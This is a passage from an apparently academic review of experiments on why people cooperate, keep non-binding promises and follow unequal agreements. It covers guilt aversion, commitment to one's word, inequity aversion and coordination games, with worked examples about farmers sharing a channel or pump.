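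A more recent experiment also suggests that a moderate minimum can help without punishment. After five rounds with no agreement, Nainggolan and colleagues let 70 of their farmers and foresters vote on a non-binding minimum for each of five further rounds. The median proposal became the minimum, which averaged 25.7 of each participant's 50 tons. Participants had already been contributing more than that, 29.8 tons on average, yet their contributions rose to 33.2 tons. Much of the improvement came from people who had been giving little or a moderate amount. Another 71 participants received a minimum of 15 tons suggested by the biorefinery's owner. This also reduced the number of very low contributions but had no significant effect on the average.

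The evidence that the voted minimum worked better than the suggested one is mixed. The difference was significant in a regression but not in a simpler test of the changes in contributions (p = 0.41). Participants also faced a milder dilemma than the farmers did. Once the group reached its target, a ton sold to the biorefinery earned its seller €150 on average, against €100 elsewhere, although selling to the biorefinery carried an even chance of a €50 loss. A selfish participant who did not mind the risk would have contributed anyway.

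An agreed minimum can reduce contributions if generous members treat it as all they owe. Nainggolan and colleagues cite several experiments, one from 2025, in which high contributors cut back after an agreement, but they found little sign of this in their own.

### Is it the talking or the agreeing?

The weak results so far come mostly from groups whose members exchanged numbers, votes or ready-made statements. Free conversation has a much larger effect. The earliest experiment reviewed in *The Group Discussion Effect* (Meleady, Hopthrow and Crisp, 2013) is one that Morton Deutsch published in 1958. Players cooperated in 71% of trials when they could communicate with their partner and in 36% when they could not. Bochet, Putterman and Toby Page had groups talk before each choice in the same ten-round game. The groups cooperated almost fully whether they talked face to face or in an anonymous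 chat room, so the effect does not depend on seeing people's faces or knowing who they are.

Conversation lets people make promises, but it also lets them explain the problem to one another and begin to feel like a group. An experiment by Robyn Dawes, Jeanne McTavish and Harriet Shaklee, published in 1977, tried to separate these effects by varying what groups did before choosing:

| Before choosing | Cooperation |
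|---|---|
| No conversation | 27% |
| Conversation about something else | 35% |
| Conversation about the dilemma | 74% |
| The same, followed by non-binding declarations of intent | 84% |

The last two rates did not differ significantly, so a round of formal declarations added little, if anything, to a discussion of the dilemma. Promises may still matter, because people who discuss a dilemma make them without an experimenter asking them to. Dannenberg and Martinsson quote a 1988 study by John Orbell, Dawes and Alphons van de Kragt, who saw "very strong pressures for everyone to make a promise" in such discussions. Some participants said they would promise only if everyone else did.

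Offering promises without conversation is a cleaner test. Bochet and Putterman did this by adding the promise sentence to the numerical announcements. In groups that could not punish, the sentence had no significant effect on contributions. But their instructions may have weakened its effect. To make clear that promises were not binding, they told participants that the computer would not stop them from entering an amount other than the one they had promised, and in every session some people chuckled or raised their eyebrows at this.

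*Encouraging cooperation* (2008) reports the reverse test, in which people could talk but had no chance to agree about the dilemma. Participants first discussed an unrelated coordination task that had real consequences for them. They then cooperated more in a prisoner's dilemma, even with people from outside their own group, so loyalty to the group cannot explain the whole effect. Sorting people into groups had only a weak effect by itself. The rise in cooperation after discussion seems to conflict with the 1977 experiment, where talking about something else raised cooperation by only 8 points. Solving a task together may put people in a cooperative frame of mind in a way that ordinary conversation does not.

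Researchers disagree about why discussion works. Meleady and colleagues describe three explanations. Members may come to identify with the group, they may see a consensus to cooperate and feel committed to it, or a few advocates of cooperation may work out the solution and persuade the rest. Meleady and colleagues doubt that identification alone is enough, because then a conversation on any subject should help about as much as one about the dilemma. In their own account, members come to understand the problem, argue over what to do, reach a consensus and make a decision, and each stage adds to cooperation. Members who only type a number or vote on a ready-made proposal skip most of those stages.

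## Why do people keep promises at a cost?

Making a promise does not change what a person would earn by breaking it. Economists have two main explanations of why people keep promises anyway. One is that they dislike letting down someone who expects them to follow through, and the other is that they want to keep their word whatever anyone expects. Only the first implies that people will be less likely to keep promises in a group whose members have little confidence in one another.

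### Guilt about letting others down

Charness and Dufwenberg (2006), in *Promises and Partnership*, argue that people feel guilty when they give others less than they believe those others expected. They call this guilt aversion. A guilt-averse person's utility is

own money − γ × (what she thinks the other person expected − what he gets),

where γ is the weight she gives to guilt, and she feels none if he gets at least what he expected.

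One test of the idea used a game in which player A first decides whether to enter a partnership with player B. If he stays out, each gets $5. If he enters, B can either take $14 and leave him with nothing, or roll a die. If she rolls, she gets $10, and he gets $12 unless the die shows a one, in which case he gets nothing. He therefore gets $10 on average when she rolls. A selfish B takes the $14, so an A who expects this stays out.

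Suppose B's γ is 0.6. If she thinks A is 50% confident that she will roll, she believes he expects $5. Her guilt from taking the $14 is then 0.6 × 5 = 3, which leaves her with 11, more than the 10 from rolling. If she promises to roll and thinks this has raised his confidence to 80%, she believes he expects $8. Her guilt rises to 4.8 and taking the money is worth only 9.2, so she prefers to roll. On this account, a promise works by changing what B thinks A expects, and this change can lead her to roll, as A expected.

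When nobody could send messages, 44% of the Bs rolled. When each B could first write a note to her A, 67% did. In a second version, where staying out paid each player $7, notes from B raised the share from 25% to 49%. Notes from A to B had no such effect. Of the 48 Bs who promised to roll, 38 (79%) were willing to do so, compared with 14 (33%) of the 43 who sent some other message or none.

Charness and Dufwenberg also paid the Bs to guess how confident the As were. In every version of the experiment, Bs who rolled gave higher guesses than Bs who did not, as guilt aversion predicts. But Bs who made a promise gave only slightly higher guesses than those who did not, 63% on average compared with 55%. Under the formula, a shift of that size changes the decision only for people whose γ is between about 0.63 and 0.73, and it would be surprising if nearly half of the participants were in such a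 narrow range. The guesses may understate the shift, because Bs were asked about the average A, not the one who had read their promise.

### Keeping one's word whatever others expect

The link between guesses and choices may also arise because people who already intend to roll assume that others expect them to. Vanberg (2008), in *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?*, therefore compared guilt aversion with the view that people prefer to keep their word. On the second view, if breaking a promise causes B a fixed 5 units of discomfort, she gives up the extra $4 and rolls, whether A is 50% or 80% confident that she will.

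To separate the two views, Vanberg had 192 students in Jena exchange messages in pairs before they knew which of them would face B's choice. Most promised to roll. The computer then picked one member of each pair to decide, and half of the time it gave her a different partner. She knew about the switch and could read the messages her new partner had received, but he did not know that anything had changed. She could therefore face someone who expected her to roll because a third person had promised to. If expectations matter, she should treat him as she would have treated her original partner, but if her own word matters, she should feel less bound.

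Deciders who had made a promise rolled 73% of the time for the person they had promised, but 54% of the time for a new partner who had received someone else's promise. Their guesses about the partner's confidence were nearly the same in both cases. Vanberg adds that the wish to keep one's word may also come from guilt. If so, the two views disagree about whether that guilt comes from disappointing an expectation or from breaking an obligation.

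Ederer and Stremitzer (2017), in *Promises and expectations*, object that switching partners separates the promiser from the person she promised, and people may care about expectations only when they raised them themselves. Their experiment keeps the pair together and changes the partner's expectations after the promise. The computer announces whether a reliable or an unreliable device will determine if the promiser can perform. The chance that she can is 5/6 with the reliable device and 1/6 with the unreliable one. She then learns whether she can perform, but her partner does not.

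The payoffs resemble those in Charness and Dufwenberg's game, and the partner gets $12 if the promiser performs in full. A partner who trusts her completely expects $10 under the reliable device and $2 under the unreliable one. If her γ is 0.6, her guilt from giving him nothing is 6 in the first case and 1.2 in the second, so she performs only in the first. If she cared only about keeping her word, the device would make no difference, because she made the same promise and can keep it either way.

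The reliable device increased performance mainly among people who had made a promise. Ederer and Stremitzer conclude that expectations matter when the person's own promise supports them, which would explain why Vanberg's switched deciders ignored promises made by others. They estimate that slightly less than half of their participants felt no guilt of this kind.

A later experiment complicates this reconciliation. *Promises and Partner-Switch* (Di Bartolomeo, Dufwenberg and Papa, 2021) added Vanberg's switch to Charness and Dufwenberg's original game, in which players know their roles from the start and only B can write. The table compares the two experiments, counting only deciders who had themselves promised to roll.

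| What the decider's final partner had received | Vanberg: guessed confidence | Vanberg: rolled | Di Bartolomeo and colleagues: guessed confidence | Di Bartolomeo and colleagues: rolled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her own promise | 80% | 73% | 70% | 74% |
| Someone else's promise | 76% | 54% | 67% | 70% |
| No promise | 62% | 52% | 54% | 59% |

Deciders in Jena behaved differently when the promise was no longer their own. In Rome, where 226 students took part, deciders changed their behaviour when their partner had received no promise. The Roman result supports guilt aversion, but it does not fit Ederer and Stremitzer's version well, because these deciders responded to expectations that someone else had raised.

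Di Bartolomeo and colleagues suggest that the two experiments studied different kinds of promise. Vanberg's students wrote back and forth, and either of them might end up deciding, so each could promise on condition that the other did too. A one-sided promise doesn't allow such a bargain. An earlier experiment by the three researchers and Francesco Passarelli, which stayed close to Vanberg's game, also supported the explanation that people prefer to keep their word. The researchers acknowledge that the students in Jena and Rome may simply have differed. If their explanation is right, Vanberg's result is the better guide to groups of equals, because members of such groups make mutual agreements rather than one-sided promises.

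People seem to care about keeping their word to someone, rather than about consistency for its own sake. Schwartz, Spires and Young (2018), in *Why do people keep their promises?*, found that a promise affected behaviour only if the other person received it. Promises that arrived after the recipient had decided whether to trust had a smaller effect. These late promises could not have won the recipient's trust, so people who kept them were not doing so just because the promise had earned them trust.

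### Do cooperators simply promise more often?

Ismayilov and Potters (2015) raise a more basic objection in *Why do promises affect trustworthiness, or do they?*, which is that people who would cooperate anyway may be more likely to promise. Suppose 50 of 100 people will cooperate whatever happens and the other 50 will not. If 40 of the cooperators and 10 of the others promise, then 80% of the people who promise will cooperate, compared with 20% of those who don't, even though no promise changed anyone's behaviour. The 79% and 33% in Charness and Dufwenberg's experiment could have arisen in this way.

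Ismayilov and Potters found that people who promised were more trustworthy even when their messages never reached the other player. They then ran sessions in which people could write to each other but could not make promises. Average cooperation did not fall, and they concluded that promises mostly come from people who are already trustworthy, rather than making people trustworthy.

This objection does not apply to every result. Vanberg's computer switched partners at random, so the deciders who kept 73% of their promises to original partners were the same kind of people as those who rolled 54% of the time for new partners. Selection also cannot explain why more Bs rolled when Charness and Dufwenberg allowed messages, although the messages may have helped for reasons other than the promises in them.

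Another way round the problem is to give everyone a reason to promise, even people who do not intend to keep their word. *Promises on the go* (2023) offered 204 students outside a German university cafeteria a choice between €1 and €4. Half could have the €4 only if they promised to put €2 in a return box on their way out. The other half could have it without promising anything and return any amount they liked. Nobody could tell which student had returned what, so a student who planned to cheat did best by promising.

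In the promise group 77% took the €4, compared with 83% in the control group. Of those who took it, 63% in the promise group and 22% in the control group returned at least €2. A few reluctant students may have avoided the promise by settling for €1, which would inflate the 63%. But even if everyone who settled for €1 is counted as having returned nothing, 48% of the whole promise group returned at least €2, compared with 19% of the whole control group. The students were randomly assigned to the two groups, so selection cannot account for a difference that large.

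The comparison cannot show how much of the effect came from the promise itself, because the students in the control group had neither promised €2 nor been asked for it. Woike and Kanngiesser (2019), in *Most People Keep Their Word Rather Than Their Money*, ran an online version that separates the request from the promise. Participants could take 5 cents, or take 15 and later decide whether to give 5 back. Of those who took the 15 cents, 33% returned at least 5 when they had merely been free to, 74% when the researchers had asked them to, and about 95% when they had promised. The request raised the share by 41 points, and the explicit promise added about 20 more.

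The word "promise" may not be essential. In a second experiment in *Promises on the go*, students took €3 and a stamp and agreed to mail back a postcard within a week. Cards arrived on time from 54% of the students who ticked a box saying "I promise that I will" and 52% of those whose box said only "I will".

These results conflict less with Ismayilov and Potters' conclusion than they seem to. Their participants could still talk when they could not make promises, and a friendly message may have committed its writer to much the same thing as a promise. The students in the cafeteria's control group had made no commitment of any kind.

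### Expecting others to break their word

In three studies by Woike and Kanngiesser with 4,453 participants, between 61% and 98% of those who promised to return money did so. Raising the stakes made only a modest difference. Among participants who had understood the rules, 98% returned a promised 10 cents and 89% returned a promised dollar. Most people who kept their promises said they did so because they had a deal or an obligation. But the money went back to the researchers, so participants didn't have to worry about whether a partner would keep a promise in return.

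Woike and Kanngiesser also paid a separate group to estimate how many participants had returned the money. The average estimate was 30% for participants who had not promised, close to the actual 33%, but only 58% for those who had written out a promise, well below the actual 95%. People seem to judge strangers' generosity fairly well but underestimate the effect of a promise.

In a group, this error can make an agreement fail even though every member would like to keep it. If the channel carries no water until all four farmers have repaired it, a farmer who works earns 32 if the other three also work and nothing otherwise, while staying at home earns her 20. She should work if she thinks the chance that all three will come is above 20/32, or 62.5%, which means being about 85% sure of each.

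If each farmer keeps her word 95% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that the other three all come is 86%, and working earns 27 on average. But a farmer who expects each of the others to come only 58% of the time puts that chance at 20% and the value of working at about 6, so she stays at home. If all four think like this, nobody repairs the channel, and each can take the result as proof that she was right to doubt the rest. The 95% figure comes from people who risked nothing by keeping their word, and it would not hold in a group with these doubts.

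### When there is an excuse

Some people keep promises mainly because they would look bad if they didn't. Grubiak (2025), in *Promises, image concerns, and excuses*, tested this by giving people an excuse. Pairs exchanged ready-made promises to do their best to bring about a split of £6 each. Either player might later have the chance to take £10 instead and leave the other with nothing. To earn the right to choose between the two splits, a player had to solve 15 short counting tasks before the computer cut her off. If she failed, the computer picked one of the splits at random.

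In one version players had five minutes, far more than they needed, so a partner who ended up with nothing could be almost certain that the other player had chosen that outcome. In the other version the cut-off could come at any second, so a player who took the £10 could let her partner believe that the computer had done it. The high rates in the first version suggest that players nearly always kept their promises when their partner would know if they didn't. A significant number broke their promises when they could let the partner blame the computer. Even then, people who could make promises were more generous than people who had not communicated.

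Grubiak also looked for self-deception. A player who wanted the £10 but did not want to see herself as a promise-breaker could work slowly, hope for the cut-off and leave the choice to chance. Grubiak found no sign that anyone did this.

The experimenter's disapproval seems to matter less than the partner's. *Comment on "Promises and Partnership"* repeats Charness and Dufwenberg's experiment under a double-blind procedure, meant to stop participants worrying about what an outsider would think, and reports that they behaved no differently from the original participants. The original game already partly hid B's choice from A too, because an A who received nothing could not tell whether B had refused to roll or had rolled a one.

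### Agreements as shared norms

Guilt aversion and the preference for keeping one's word both explain promise-keeping by an individual's own motives. A third approach starts from what people jointly regard as right. In *Norms and Contracting*, Kessler and Leider (2012) argue that an unenforceable "handshake" sets a norm for the people who make it. In their model, a person's utility is her money minus a discomfort that grows the further she falls short of the norm.

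In one of their games, two players each choose a number from 0 to 10, and each step up costs the chooser 2 units and gives the other player 6. Suppose a player who chooses less than she should feels discomfort equal to the square of the shortfall divided by four. If there is no agreement and ordinary decency requires a 4, she chooses 0, because her discomfort of 4 is less than the combined cost and discomfort of any higher choice. If the two shake hands on 10, choosing 0 would cause her discomfort of 25, and her best choice is 6. She breaks the agreement, but it still raises her choice from 0 to 6. Adherence figures alone can therefore understate an agreement's effect, as they may have done for the Ethiopian villagers who gave more than half of their money after agreeing to give all of it.

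Kessler and Leider designed their experiment to rule out selection. Before each round, players said whether they wanted each of three contracts: a handshake, an enforceable minimum, and both together. The computer then decided at random which contract, if any, was available. The researchers could therefore compare players who had asked for all three and differed only in what they got. The handshake moved choices substantially towards the best joint outcome in all four games tested. In three of them, no other contract did better than the handshake alone.

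In *A Meeting of the Minds*, Krupka, Leider and Jiang (2014) measured the norm directly. They described two of these games to new participants, who rated how socially appropriate each choice was and earned money for matching others' ratings. An agreement to be as generous as possible made doing so more appropriate and made any less generous choice inappropriate, even if it was still very generous.

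Krupka and colleagues then used these ratings to predict the choices of people who had played the games. The ratings predicted behaviour better than a dislike of lying did. Guilt aversion predicted better than the ratings in one game but poorly across both games. Adding the ratings to either explanation improved its predictions. They conclude that agreements work partly by changing what people think is right and partly by changing what they expect.

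The estimates of what honouring an agreement is worth range from about 10% of a player's earnings in the game described above to more than 120% in a price-cutting game like the cartel experiment. The value people place on keeping their word evidently varies from one agreement to another.

### Honest people who would rather not agree

A group can also lose the benefit of an agreement because its most honest members refuse to make one. Dufwenberg, Servátka and Vadovič (2016), in *Honesty and Informal Agreements*, model two people who never break their word but find it unpleasant to resist temptation. Each values an informal agreement at the money it brings her minus the discomfort of resisting, which grows with the amount she could gain by cheating. An enforceable contract causes no such discomfort, because the penalty removes the temptation. The same person may therefore sign a contract but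 refuse an informal agreement on the same terms.

The idea also applies to the farmers' ordinary public goods game, in which each earns 20 without an agreement. Suppose the cost of resisting is the square of the temptation divided by ten.

| Agreed contribution | Earnings if all comply | Gain from cheating | Cost of resisting | Value to an honest farmer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 32 | 12 | 14.4 | 17.6 |
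| 10 | 26 | 6 | 3.6 | 22.4 |

She accepts the modest agreement but turns down the ambitious one, even though she would have kept it. This assumes that the cost rises faster than the temptation. If the two rose in proportion, she would accept both agreements or neither.

Dufwenberg and colleagues tested four versions of the model. The one that clearly did best assumes that people divide the money equally, unless the temptation would leave one of them no better off than with no deal. If the researchers are right, a refusal to agree is poor evidence of an intention to free-ride. The Nepalese villagers who voted against full contribution still gave about half of their money, though they may have had other reasons for voting no.

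### From two people to a group

Most of these experiments involve two people, and often only one of them has a promise to keep. In a group, several people must keep their promises. If each of four members independently kept her word as often as Vanberg's deciders did with their original partners, all four would keep it 28% of the time.

Breaking a promise to a group also disappoints more people, but guilt aversion alone does not determine how much that matters. A farmer who breaks an agreement on full contribution gains 12 and lets three people down by 8 each. If she feels guilty about the total of 24, she will keep the agreement when her γ is above 0.5. If she considers only the 8 that each person loses, her γ must be above 1.5, and a larger group gives her no extra reason to keep it.

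Low expectations weaken this motive further. If the others thought she was only 58% likely to contribute, she would be letting each of them down by 4.6 instead of 8, and even a farmer who adds up the guilt would need a γ above 0.86 to contribute. A farmer who simply wants to keep her word is not affected by their expectations. But in a mutual agreement she may regard her promise as conditional on the others keeping theirs, and then she too needs to trust all of them, not just one.

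Broken promises are also easier to hide in a group. In a pair, each person usually knows who is to blame. If four farmers can see only the total in their shared account, any of them could be responsible for a missing 20 units. Grubiak's results suggest that some members would take advantage of this.

Finally, if a group decides by majority, the members who voted no have promised nothing. If people prefer to keep their word, opponents of an agreement should therefore break it more often than supporters, as they did in the price-fixing experiment. Guilt aversion predicts the same result only if members expected less of the opponents than of the supporters. But supporters may also have been more confident that their partners would comply, which in that game was a good reason to comply themselves.

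## Are unequal agreements broken more often?

In the unequal agreement described earlier, three farmers contribute 10 each and the fourth contributes 20, so the three earn 30 each and she earns 20. She would gain 12 by defecting, the same as under equal terms. If she cared only about money, or only about keeping her word, she would treat the two agreements alike. Economists usually explain why she might break the unequal one more readily by assuming that people compare their earnings with other people's.

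### The cost of being behind

In 1999 the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed a formula for inequity aversion, a dislike of earning less than others and, usually more weakly, of earning more. Between two people, a person's utility is

own money − α × (how far she is behind) − β × (how far she is ahead).

Someone with an α of 0.5 feels as bad about being a dollar behind as about losing 50 cents. The weight on being ahead, β, is no larger than α and is below 1. In a larger group, the formula averages the gaps over the other members.

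Suppose the fourth farmer has an α and a β of 0.7. Under the equal agreement, she gets 32 by contributing 20. If she contributed nothing, she would earn 44 but be 20 ahead of everyone else, which is worth 44 − 0.7 × 20 = 30 to her, so she keeps the agreement. Under the unequal agreement, contributing 20 while the others contribute 10 leaves her 10 behind and is worth 20 − 7 = 13 to her. Contributing nothing is worth 25. Her best choice is to break the agreement and contribute 10 like the others, which gives everyone 26. With a β below 0.6, she would break both agreements.

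Inequity aversion is easier to detect when breaking an agreement brings no money. For example, two farmers, a man and a woman, share a pump. Using it in the morning is worth M to either farmer, and using it in the evening is worth a smaller amount, n. If both turn up at the same time, neither gets any water. They agree that he will take the morning and she will take the evening.

If she expects him to keep the agreement, taking the evening is worth n − α(M − n) to her, because she earns n and is M − n behind. Turning up in the morning as well would leave both of them with nothing, which is worth 0. She therefore keeps the agreement only if

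α ≤ n/(M − n).

When the morning is worth 10 and the evening 7, she refuses only if her α is above 2.33. If the evening is worth 1 instead, she refuses if her α is above 0.11. She is more likely to refuse when the gap between the two is wider, and also when n is smaller, because n is what she gives up by refusing.

### Six versions of the pump game

Anbarcı, Feltovich and Gürdal (2018) tested this threshold in *Payoff inequity reduces the effectiveness of correlated–equilibrium recommendations* on 288 people in Istanbul, most of them undergraduates. Each person played one of six versions of the game, with payoffs in Turkish lira and changing partners. In nine of the rounds, a computer suggested the better-paid choice to one player and the worse-paid choice to the other. Each player was equally likely to get the better one, both knew what the other had been told, and neither had to comply.

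| M, n | Threshold for α | Followed the unfavourable suggestion | Followed the favourable suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13, 1 | 0.08 | 41% | 92% |
| 10, 1 | 0.11 | 47% | 87% |
| 7, 1 | 0.17 | 58% | 91% |
| 10, 4 | 0.67 | 67% | 94% |
| 13, 7 | 1.17 | 79% | 87% |
| 10, 7 | 2.33 | 84% | 92% |

People followed unfavourable suggestions more often when the threshold was higher, but favourable suggestions show no such pattern. Some of the games differ in both the gap between the players' payoffs and the cost of refusing, but others hold one of the two fixed. In the top three rows, refusing always costs 1 lira, and the share who followed unfavourable suggestions rises from 41% to 58% as the gap narrows from 12 lira to 6 (p ≈ 0.04). In the games that pay 7 and 1, 10 and 4, and 13 and 7, the gap is always 6 lira, and the share rises from 58% to 79% as the cost of refusing rises from 1 lira to 7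 (p ≈ 0.005).

A selfish player who doubts her partner would produce the same ranking. Suppose she thinks the favoured player will make the better-paid choice with probability *q*. Following her suggestion earns her *q*n on average, and taking the better-paid choice herself earns (1 − *q*)M, so she follows only if *q* is at least M/(M + n). This threshold falls steadily from 93% in the first row of the table to 59% in the last. Anbarcı and colleagues leave this doubt out of their model by assuming that players who receive an unfavourable suggestion expect their partners to follow the favourable one.

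Such doubts would have been justified in the two most unequal games. When the payoffs were 13 and 1, a player who followed the unfavourable suggestion earned 0.92 lira on average, while one who ignored it earned 1.08, because 8% of favoured players gave way. Refusing also earned more when the payoffs were 10 and 1. Selfishness alone could therefore explain the refusals in both games.

Doubt about partners cannot explain the refusals so easily when the payoffs were 10 and 4. Following the suggestion then earned about 3.8 lira and refusing it about 0.6, yet a third of the players refused. They may have resented the smaller share or been too pessimistic about their partners. Some may have made mistakes, since about one in ten people ignored even the favourable suggestion. Doubt probably played some part, because people were more likely to follow a suggestion if doing so would have paid off in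 the previous round, by up to about 30 percentage points when the suggestion was unfavourable.

Even very unequal suggestions helped pairs coordinate. If partners chose independently, the reported rates imply that pairs playing for 13 and 1 coordinated about 42% of the time with suggestions and 30% without. For pairs playing for 10 and 7, the figures are 79% and 48%.

The experiment is only indirect evidence about agreements, because a computer proposed the outcome and the players never agreed to it. A player who had promised to take the smaller share would have had an additional reason to follow the proposal. She might then have followed it more often, and this increase might have been larger in some games than in others.

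### Equal chances and unequal results

A group can make an unequal outcome fairer by drawing lots for the better share, so that each player has the same chances. If the payoffs are 10 and 1, both players can expect 5.5 on average before the draw, and a player who judges fairness by chances has no reason to object. But if she loses, she gets 1 and the other player gets 10. With an α of only 0.2, her share is then worth 1 − 0.2 × 9 = −0.8 to her, so she would rather both got nothing. She can therefore refuse to accept the result even if she agreed to the draw sincerely.

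Something like this may have happened in Istanbul. In the last nine rounds, one player in each pair could decide whether both would receive suggestions. These players asked for them 78% of the time and were not systematically more reluctant to ask in the more unequal games. Anbarcı and colleagues suggest that people may not foresee how much they will dislike the result. The player who had asked for a suggestion was no more likely to follow it than her partner was. Both followed suggestions more often than in the rounds where these came automatically, but they also had more experience by then.

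Giving players unequal chances of being favoured seems to matter less. Anbarcı and colleagues cite an experiment by Kurz, Orland and Posadzy in which varying these chances had little effect on whether people followed the suggestions. A biased draw can therefore still help a group coordinate, at least when the players have no say in setting it up.

Sometimes the person with the larger share is the one who refuses. In *Following Recommendations from Public and Private Correlation Devices*, Bone, Drouvelis and colleagues (2024) used a game called Chicken, in which each player can insist or yield. If one insists and the other yields, the one who insists earns 17 and the other earns 11. If both yield, they earn 14 each, and if both insist, they earn 2 each. A fair draw determined which player was advised to insist and which to yield. Players followed the unfavourable suggestion to yield 88% of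 the time, but the favourable suggestion to insist only 69%.

The high rate of yielding fits the inequity-aversion formula. A player who insisted against an insisting partner would get 2 instead of 11, so insisting is worthwhile only if her α is above 1.5 (9/6). The favoured players' reluctance to insist is harder to interpret, because it could reflect either inequity aversion or caution. A player with a β above 0.5 would prefer 14 each to getting 17 while her partner gets 11. But yielding is also safer, since a player who yields gets at least 11, while one who insists could get 2. A favoured player who yielded to a yielding partner did not reduce the pair's total, which is 28 either way.

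### Inequality, conflict and doubt

In the pump game, both farmers want the morning. Raising its value makes the outcome more unequal, but it also increases their conflict of interest. *The Pizza Night Game* (Isoni, Sugden and Zheng, 2020) separates these two effects by describing an Italian couple who have to meet at one of two pizzerias but cannot call each other. The wife enjoys pizza more than her husband, so the outcome is unequal wherever they meet. But neither cares which pizzeria it is, and one is the obvious choice because it is Italian.

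In the experiment, players chose between two discs on a screen. In one example, one player earned £13 and the other £8 whichever way they coordinated. Such inequality did not stop players from settling on the obvious solution. Inequality also did not stop pairs from reaching an outcome that paid both players more. Coordination failed mainly when the two players preferred different solutions.

This result limits what one can conclude from the Istanbul experiment, where inequality and conflict of interest always increased together. But it does not refute the inequity-aversion formula. When the payoffs are £13 and £8, the player getting £8 would prefer nothing for both only with an α above 8/5, or 1.6. By Fehr and Schmidt's estimates, which Anbarcı and colleagues quote, about 90% of people have an α of 1 or less. The formula therefore predicts few refusals at this level of inequality, and more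 extreme inequality might still lead to refusals.

If conflict of interest is the main obstacle, the same unequal shares could be more or less stable depending on whether the person who gets less could do better under another arrangement. If one of two farmers sharing a pump earns more whichever of them goes first, because her soil is better, the other has no better arrangement to hold out for. But if he earns less only because he agreed to go second, he can try to force a change by turning up in the morning to go first.

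Cason and Sharma (2006), in *Recommended Play and Correlated Equilibria*, offer evidence that doubt about other players can matter more than inequality. Participants in their hawk-dove game (also called Chicken) were reluctant to follow some of the private suggestions they received. This reluctance disappeared when they played against robots that always followed suggestions, even when the robots' earnings went to other people. In that case, participants had the same reason for envy or generosity as before, but they no longer had to guess what a partner would do. Cason and Sharma conclude that uncertainty about others' behaviour, not concern about their earnings, explains the refusals.

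The same method could show whether the Istanbul players refused because they doubted what the other player would do. A robot would be certain to make the better-paid choice, and another person would receive its 10 lira. If a third of players still refused 4 lira, doubt could not explain their refusal.

People may also care less about fairness when they are trying to coordinate than when they are only dividing money. In *Coordination with third-party externalities*, Bland and Nikiforakis (2015) studied players whose choices affected a bystander's earnings. Players were willing to pay something to avoid seriously harming the bystander, but when their own interests conflicted with the bystander's, many ignored even large effects. People who had shown concern for others in a separate task that only involved allocating money often acted as if they were selfish when they had to coordinate. But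 this is mainly evidence about concern for someone who earns less, and people may feel differently when they are the ones earning less.

### When people only believe that others mind

An agreement can fail because of inequality even if nobody dislikes inequality, as long as the favoured member expects the other to refuse. Chmura, Kube and colleagues (2005), in *Testing (beliefs about) social preferences*, found signs of this in an experiment at the University of Bonn. Two players chose at the same time between 225 points each and another outcome that usually paid both more, but often unequally. If their choices did not match, both got nothing from the game.

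The table shows five versions in which the second outcome was better for both players. Twenty pairs played each version once. The second column gives the α at which 250 − α × gap equals 225. Above that value, the less favoured player would prefer the equal outcome.

| Points for favoured player, other player | α above which the other prefers 225 each | Favoured players who chose the higher-paying outcome | Other players who chose it |
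|---|---|---|---|
| 250, 250 | none | 70% | 65% |
| 325, 250 | 0.33 | 80% | 65% |
| 375, 250 | 0.20 | 50% | 70% |
| 400, 250 | 0.17 | 60% | 70% |
| 475, 250 | 0.11 | 65% | 75% |

As the gap grew, the less favoured players chose the unequal outcome slightly more often, although a dislike of being behind should have made them choose it less. The favoured players hesitated, even though the formula implies that they prefer the unequal outcome at any permitted value of β. In the 375-point version, a favoured player who cared about money should have chosen it if he thought his partner had at least a 37.5% chance of doing the same. In fact, 70% of partners did.

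Many participants wrote in a questionnaire that they had tried to guess what the other player would do. Chmura and colleagues conclude that the belief that others dislike inequality explains the players' choices better than the players' own dislike of it. These beliefs were often wrong, which reduced the players' earnings. Of the 100 pairs in the table, 43 reached the higher-paying outcome, 9 settled on 225 each, and 48 failed to coordinate.

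The samples were small, though. The drop from 80% to 50% among favoured players is a difference of six people. A second experiment, in which 61 pairs each faced a different payoff for the first player, showed a similar pattern. First players began to avoid the unequal outcome when their own payoff reached about 360, while all the second players chose it when that payoff was between 325 and 440. This is also weak evidence, because only one pair faced each payoff.

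Gueye, Quérou and Soubeyran (2020) argue in *Social Preferences and Coordination* that the Bonn experiment cannot separate the effect of inequality from differences between the people in each version. In their own experiment, 270 people played in fixed groups of three, and every group faced both high and low inequality. If all three members joined a project, they earned 111, 87 and 60 points under high inequality and 62, 61 and 60 under low inequality. The third member also earned 60 points by staying out, so she could not gain by joining. If she joined and either of the others did not, she earned between 10 and 38.

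The third member therefore had no selfish reason to join, and a dislike of earning less than the others should have made her less willing under high inequality. In the first ten rounds, however, third members joined 37% of the time under high inequality and 19% under low inequality. Everyone joined in 28% of groups under high inequality, compared with 11% under low inequality. When the other two had already joined, the third member's participation added 48 points to their combined earnings under high inequality, but only 2 under low inequality. Gueye and colleagues infer that people cared about the group's total.

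Their favoured members did not hold back either, contrary to what the Bonn results might suggest. But these members also had more to gain from joining under high inequality, which could have outweighed any doubts about the third member. The experiment gives some evidence that people will sometimes accept a smaller share for the sake of the total, but weaker evidence that favoured members always expect them to.

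In a larger group, mistaken beliefs about one member can stop everyone from carrying out an agreement. In the earlier example, the channel carries no water until all four farmers have repaired it. Suppose the agreement gives three of them 34 each and the fourth 26, while anyone who stays at home keeps 20. All four gain if they all keep the agreement, and the fourth does not mind earning less. But the other three think there is an even chance that she resents the terms and will stay away.

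Each of the three should work only if the chance that everyone else comes is at least 20/34, or 59%. Even if they trust one another completely, they put that chance at 50%, so they stay at home. The fourth needs to be 77% sure that the three will come, and if she guesses what they are thinking, she stays at home too.

Their suspicion is too strong if Fehr and Schmidt's estimates are roughly correct. If the others are certain to work, the fourth farmer prefers to stay at home only when 26 − 8α is less than 20, which requires an α above 0.75. This calculation leaves out any discomfort she would feel about making the others lose their contributions, which would make her even less likely to stay at home. According to the estimates, about 60% of people have an α of 0.5 or less and 90% have an α of 1 or less, so between 10% and 40% would stay at home.

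In this case she could reassure them by saying that she accepts the terms and will come. They would have reason to believe her, since nobody gains by misleading the others when the channel needs all four farmers. The players in Bonn had no chance to give each other such assurances.

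## What do groups agree when equal shares reduce the total?

In the pump game, the farmers' total earnings were the same whoever took the morning. But when some members benefit more than others from a shared project, insisting on equal earnings can reduce the total, as in the earlier example with one high-benefit player.

### A game with unequal returns

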